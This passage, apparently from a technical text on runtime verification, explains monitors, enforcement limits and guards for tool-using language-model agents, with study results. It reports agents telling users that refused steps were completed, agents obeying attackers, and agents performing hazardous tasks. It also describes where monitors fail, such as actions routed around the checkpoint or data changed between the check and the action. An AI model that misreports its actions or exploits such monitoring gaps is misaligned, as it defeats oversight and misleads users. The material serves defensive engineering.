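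| Model of the agent | the screen shows the maximum instead of the charge | animation, or model checking against a suitable property | nobody states a property that mentions the screen |
| Model of the device | a press adds 12 mV, not 10 | measuring the real device | the device changes after the measurement |
| Assumption about the environment | the operating system never returns a resource | monitoring, if the assumption has a deadline | without a deadline, no finite record refutes it |
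| Program | "reset" stops working after two presses of "beam" | conformance testing | the program has more hidden states than the tests allow for |
| Processing function | the charge jumps from 20 to 40 | separate tests or a proof of the function | the testers assume the function is correct |
| Sensor or belief | the car believes a gap of 10 metres is safe | calibration, or comparison with an independent sensor | the same fault misleads both sensors |
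| Compiler or proof checker | the compiler mistranslates a guard | a verified compiler, or a second proof checker | both checkers contain the same error |

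## Watching and restricting the running agent

A runtime monitor checks the deployed agent's run step by step against a stated property, often a formula the engineer has already used in model checking. It can detect problems that arise after earlier proofs and tests are finished, such as a drifting sensor or an operating system that keeps a resource longer than anyone assumed. Unlike a model checker, which covers all runs of a model, a monitor covers only the part of one run of the real system that has already happened.

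### Three verdicts

Let u be the finite sequence of states so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a monitor three possible verdicts on a property φ, which we can call:

- "satisfied", if uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w
- "violated", if uw satisfies φ for no continuation w
- "not yet known", in all other cases.

On the shared computer, the monitor starts at "not yet known" for each of these properties:

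| Property | Verdicts it can reach later |
|---|---|
| resource 1 never has two holders | violated |
| user 2 eventually finishes | satisfied |
| whenever user 2 claims resource 2, user 2 eventually gets it | none |
| user 2 finishes within 20 steps | satisfied or violated |

The first two rows differ because one property is a safety property and the other is a liveness property. A clash over resource 1 permanently violates the safety property, but the monitor can never confirm that property because a clash could still happen later. It can never report a violation of the liveness property because user 2 could still finish at the next step. The monitor never reaches a verdict on the third property because a future claim could go unanswered and a claim not yet answered could still succeed.

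Here w can be any sequence of states. If we restrict w to continuations that the rules permit, the monitor can report, as soon as the two users get stuck, that user 2 will never finish, though this verdict depends on the rules being right.

Some monitors divide "not yet known" into "possibly satisfied" and "possibly violated", so different tools can give different verdicts on the same run. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives an example from simulated missions. The monitoring tool MonPoly, which has only two verdicts, reported a definite violation where a four-valued monitor returned "possibly violated".

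### Monitoring the shared computer

To check that the operating system never has resource 2 for more than L states in a row, the monitor needs only a counter. The counter goes up by one in each state where "os has r2" is true and resets to zero in any other state. The monitor reports a violation when the counter exceeds L.

In the fourteen-step run traced earlier, the operating system has resource 2 in eight states, from time 5 to time 12.

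| Time | Counter | Verdict for L = 5 | Verdict for L = 8 | "User 2 eventually finishes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 5 | 1 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 9 | 5 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 10 | 6 | violated | not yet known | not yet known |
| 12 | 8 | violated | not yet known | not yet known |
| 13 | 0 | violated | not yet known | not yet known |
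| 14 | 0 | violated | not yet known | satisfied |

With a limit of five, the alarm sounds at time 10, although user 1 finished at time 3 and user 2 will finish at time 14. With a limit of eight, it never sounds. The monitor works correctly in both cases, but with the lower limit it reports a harmless delay as a violation.

A monitor that started counting at time 4, when the operating system takes the resource, would reach nine and raise an alarm even with a limit of eight.

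### Choosing a limit

A limit should come from a requirement where possible. We found earlier that a user who never loses a claim finishes within 2(k + 1) + 1 steps, provided nobody occupies a missing resource for more than k steps in a row. If the user has to finish within 25 steps, k can be at most 11. The counter should then include every other holder, since the user has to wait for user 1 as well as the operating system. If an operator needs three steps to free a resource, it makes sense to add a warning at eight steps.

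Past runs show how often a limit would cause false alarms. If we have recorded n maintenance periods and the next one is of the same kind, the probability that it will be longer than all of them is at most 1/(n + 1). Setting the limit at the longest of 99 periods therefore gives a false alarm in at most 1% of cases. A limit of eight, based only on the run above, could give a false alarm in up to half of cases. If normal maintenance often takes longer than the requirement allows, no limit will help, and somebody has to change the maintenance schedule or the requirement.

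*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns state machines from recorded runs of language-model agents, then uses them to stop failing runs early. This is useful when nobody has written a specification, but how common a run is does not reliably indicate whether it breaks a rule.

Limits on rates, such as "the operating system has resource 2 in at most 30 of the last 100 states", need more than ordinary temporal logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that past-time temporal logic has no arithmetic. The engineer has to encode the count as extra states or use a richer logic.

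### Unmanned aircraft and broken assumptions

In *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009) used TAL to monitor unmanned aircraft. A planner produces the mission plan, and engineers attach conditions to the whole mission or to individual actions. For example, a condition might require a box to stay attached until the aircraft reaches its destination.

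The monitor evaluates such conditions by progression. After each new state, it rewrites the formula into what still has to be true from the next state on, so it doesn't have to store the whole flight. While the aircraft is on its way with the box attached, the formula stays the same. If the box falls off, the formula becomes false, and the system can make a new plan. After one second, a ten-second deadline becomes a nine-second deadline.

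In Doherty and colleagues' TAL-based mission language, the rule for flying somewhere gives the flight's duration and fuel use, so a monitor could also compare both with the instruments. But the language allows a gap between two tasks in sequence, so starting the second one late doesn't violate the mission unless it includes a timing constraint.

In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) use the same description of the environment for verification and monitoring. Before deployment, the model checker AJPF verifies the agent against this description. After deployment, a monitor compares the description with the events that occur. When they differ, the engineer learns that the proof no longer covers the current run.

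We can also monitor the assumptions that user 1 needed. A monitor can immediately detect if somebody takes a resource away from user 1. For the other assumptions, it needs the versions with deadlines given earlier, which limit how long a resource stays occupied and how many claims user 1 loses in a row. An alarm from any of these monitors means that the guarantee no longer applies, though the user may still finish, as user 2 did after the alarm at time 10.

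### What blocking can enforce

A monitor placed between the agent and its environment can also stop an action before it happens. Basin et al. (2012) summarise Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) as showing that execution monitoring can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor that can only stop runs can't enforce a policy that is not a safety property without also blocking permitted behaviour. Such a policy forbids some run even though every finite beginning of that run could still continue into a permitted one. The monitor must either let the forbidden run go ahead or stop it at some step, which also stops a permitted run that begins the same way.

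Some policies depend on more than one possible run. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends on how its output would have differed with another secret, but the monitor observes only one run.

Even a safety property may be impossible to enforce. Basin et al. separate actions that the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. On the shared computer, the monitor can prevent the livelock by refusing user 2's request for resource 2 while user 1 has resource 1. It can't enforce the five-state limit this way, because the violation is caused by the passing of time, which the monitor can only observe. It could stop the operating system from ever taking the resource, but that would also block short maintenance.

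A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than refuse actions. If it can drop the resource on the operating system's behalf, it can enforce the limit. If it can delay actions, it can also enforce the rule that every shipment must eventually be followed by a payment, by holding each shipment and releasing it together with its payment.

### Rules for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually acts by calling tools, such as a program that cancels a reservation. The model's reasoning is hard to specify, but each call has a name and arguments that a monitor can check.

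*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines rules that each have a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule triggers on a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider.

They tested handwritten rules on a household robot, a driving system and an agent that runs code. Without rules, the robot carried out between 15% and 79% of hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in nine of ten categories. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

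The code agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. They flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, but inspection showed that none of those contained the risk in question. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91%, and most of the programs they missed belonged to one category, side-channel vulnerabilities. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless, so a rule that stopped the agent would have blocked some legitimate work. Evaluating a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, in tasks that took about 10 to 25 seconds.

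### Rules about order and time

Many policies depend on what happened earlier. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules state what must come before or after a call. For example, the agent may look up an order only after it has identified the user, and only if the order belongs to that user.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and has a solver check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the verdict would be "violated", so Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. With open models, Agent-C can run this check while the model is still writing the call, which uses fewer tokens than asking for a new one.

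Kamath and colleagues used simulated customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. These results are for the open model Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, except that the times are averages over both kinds of task.

| Guard | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
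| DynaGuard, a language model as judge | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

Agent-C raised success here because a rejected call often led the model to the step it had skipped. This doesn't always happen, and on the airline tasks the same model completed 35.8% with Agent-C and 38.7% with AgentSpec. Stronger models broke fewer rules in normal use, but on 17 adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in about 29% without a guard and in none with Agent-C. The models date from 2025, so unguarded agents may do better now.

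Rules can also include time limits. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses the rule that an agent may export data only if the owner has consented within the last 24 hours. In its example, the owner consents at hours 0 and 50, and the agent exports at hours 12, 48 and 60. Only the export at hour 48 breaks the rule. Four monitoring programs gave this result, and one of them has been proved correct.

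That study examined recorded runs, and its monitor flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks. We can't conclude that blocking would have stopped 70% of them, because after a refusal the agent would have done something else, possibly something worse. We would have to run it again to find out.

### State machines that fix the workflow

Another approach uses ordinary code to select each step and the model to carry it out. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that this is the only way to enforce a workflow's rules, because a model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt but cannot skip a branch that the program executes.

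*MarkovSim* (2026) does this for engineering simulations. For each step of the plan, the agent generates modelling operations and verifies them. If a check fails, it refines the operations and verifies them again, and it can ask the engineer for help. This looks much like an X-machine in which the model supplies the processing functions. The testing methods described earlier could therefore check the transitions between states but not the work done inside them.

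An engineer can search such a machine before connecting any model to it. Stately's *Testing and verification*, the documentation of a state-machine library still in alpha, describes a search of a refund service. The search tries refunds of 0, 1, 100, 100.01 and 500, with the order found, missing or impossible to look up, and finds no path to an illegal refund. If the search finishes, it proves that no such path exists for the listed values. To extend the proof to all amounts, the engineer has to show that every other amount follows the same branches as one of those tested.

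*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model itself write a state machine for each request, as a plan with states and guarded transitions. Before the agent calls any tool, an automatic verifier checks that the plan respects the tools' requirements, cannot get stuck and follows the policy. If the policy requires the agent to check whether a flight has already departed before cancelling it, the verifier rejects a plan without that check. A monitor then checks each tool call, because the agent may deviate from the plan.

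Across 207 tasks and four models, no run with the monitor violated a rule, while the other guards kept at most 93% of runs free of violations. This result is largely due to the design, because the monitor blocks the same violations that the evaluation counts, and He and colleagues corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Task success is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, it rose on airline tasks from 52% without a guard to 88% with the monitor, while the cost per task rose from $0.32 to $0.80.

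Without a guard, the same model finished 30.2% of 43 longer tasks with files and documents, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it finished 18.6%, all within the rules, so the total number of finished tasks fell by more than a third.

In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor to the full system brought them to zero. But the monitor can't make the agent act, so blocking can't enforce the rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A verified plan includes that step on every path to successful completion, although the agent may still abandon the plan halfway.

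### How much to show and how much to enforce

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared four ways of using the same task rules. The agent had to complete a ten-step project over 44 turns of conversation. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them repeated. A run counted as successful only if the agent did everything it should and nothing it shouldn't.

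| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| an instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| the instruction, and refusal of forbidden steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

An accurate checklist helped little. In one run, the agent noted that a step was already marked as done, then repeated it. Reasoning narrowed the differences, so enforcement matters most for agents that often break the rules.

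Refusing an agent's step can mislead the user, because the agent's reply may still present the step as completed. In one test, this happened with 70 of 86 refused steps. When the system reported the refusal in the same turn, it happened with none of 89 refused steps.

### What precise names guarantee

Suppose a rule depends only on the names and arguments of calls and on recorded facts. A monitor can then guarantee that no forbidden call takes place, whatever the model produces and whoever is trying to mislead it, on these conditions:

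- Every action passes through the monitor.
- The recorded facts are still true when the action takes place.
- The tools do what their descriptions say.

The first condition is hard to meet. To enforce a rule against deleting files, a check might search the agent's code for the command "rm", but a program can delete a file in many other ways. It is safer to check at a point that every deletion has to pass through, such as the file system's permissions.

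The second condition can fail in a proactive environment. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data their rules refer to. If another program changes the owner of an order after the check but before the call, the agent may reveal the order to the wrong person even though the monitor worked correctly. A database can prevent this by checking the condition and carrying out the action as one indivisible operation. For a robot, some time always passes between checking that a path is clear and driving along it.

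### When a model has to judge the condition

Conditions such as "the user has asked for this step" or "the message is offensive" have no exact test, so a learned classifier has to detect them. The monitor then acts on the classifier's output, even when it is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured how matching errors affect enforcement. Their system uses a language model to match each request to a step of the project. When another model reworded the requests, about 97.6% of the matches were still right, but the success rate with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%. Small error rates add up over a long conversation. If errors were independent, only 0.976⁴⁴, or about 34%, of 44-turn runs would have no wrong match. More runs than that succeeded, so some errors must have been harmless or occurred together.

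In another test, the agent had to recognise from free text when something was due. Enforcement lowered the smaller model's success rate to 55%, from 63% with no help. The system refused about 22 of the agent's choices per run, and 17 of those had been right.

Translating a vague condition into code only moves the difficulty. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robot. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants, and another failed to recognise that a kettle full of wine shouldn't go on the stove. They report a recall of 70.96%, which means the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. (They also describe their precision of 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, but that share is the recall.)

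A learned judge is better suited to reviewing recorded runs than to deciding what an agent may do. Microsoft's Agent-Pex uses a model to extract rules from an agent's prompts and score recorded runs against them, and it has evaluated more than 5,000 runs. People can examine the runs with the worst scores and turn recurring problems into exact rules. If a classifier has to act during a run, its mistakes do less harm when the system asks the user about doubtful cases instead of refusing them, though this doesn't catch dangerous cases that the classifier wrongly labels safe.
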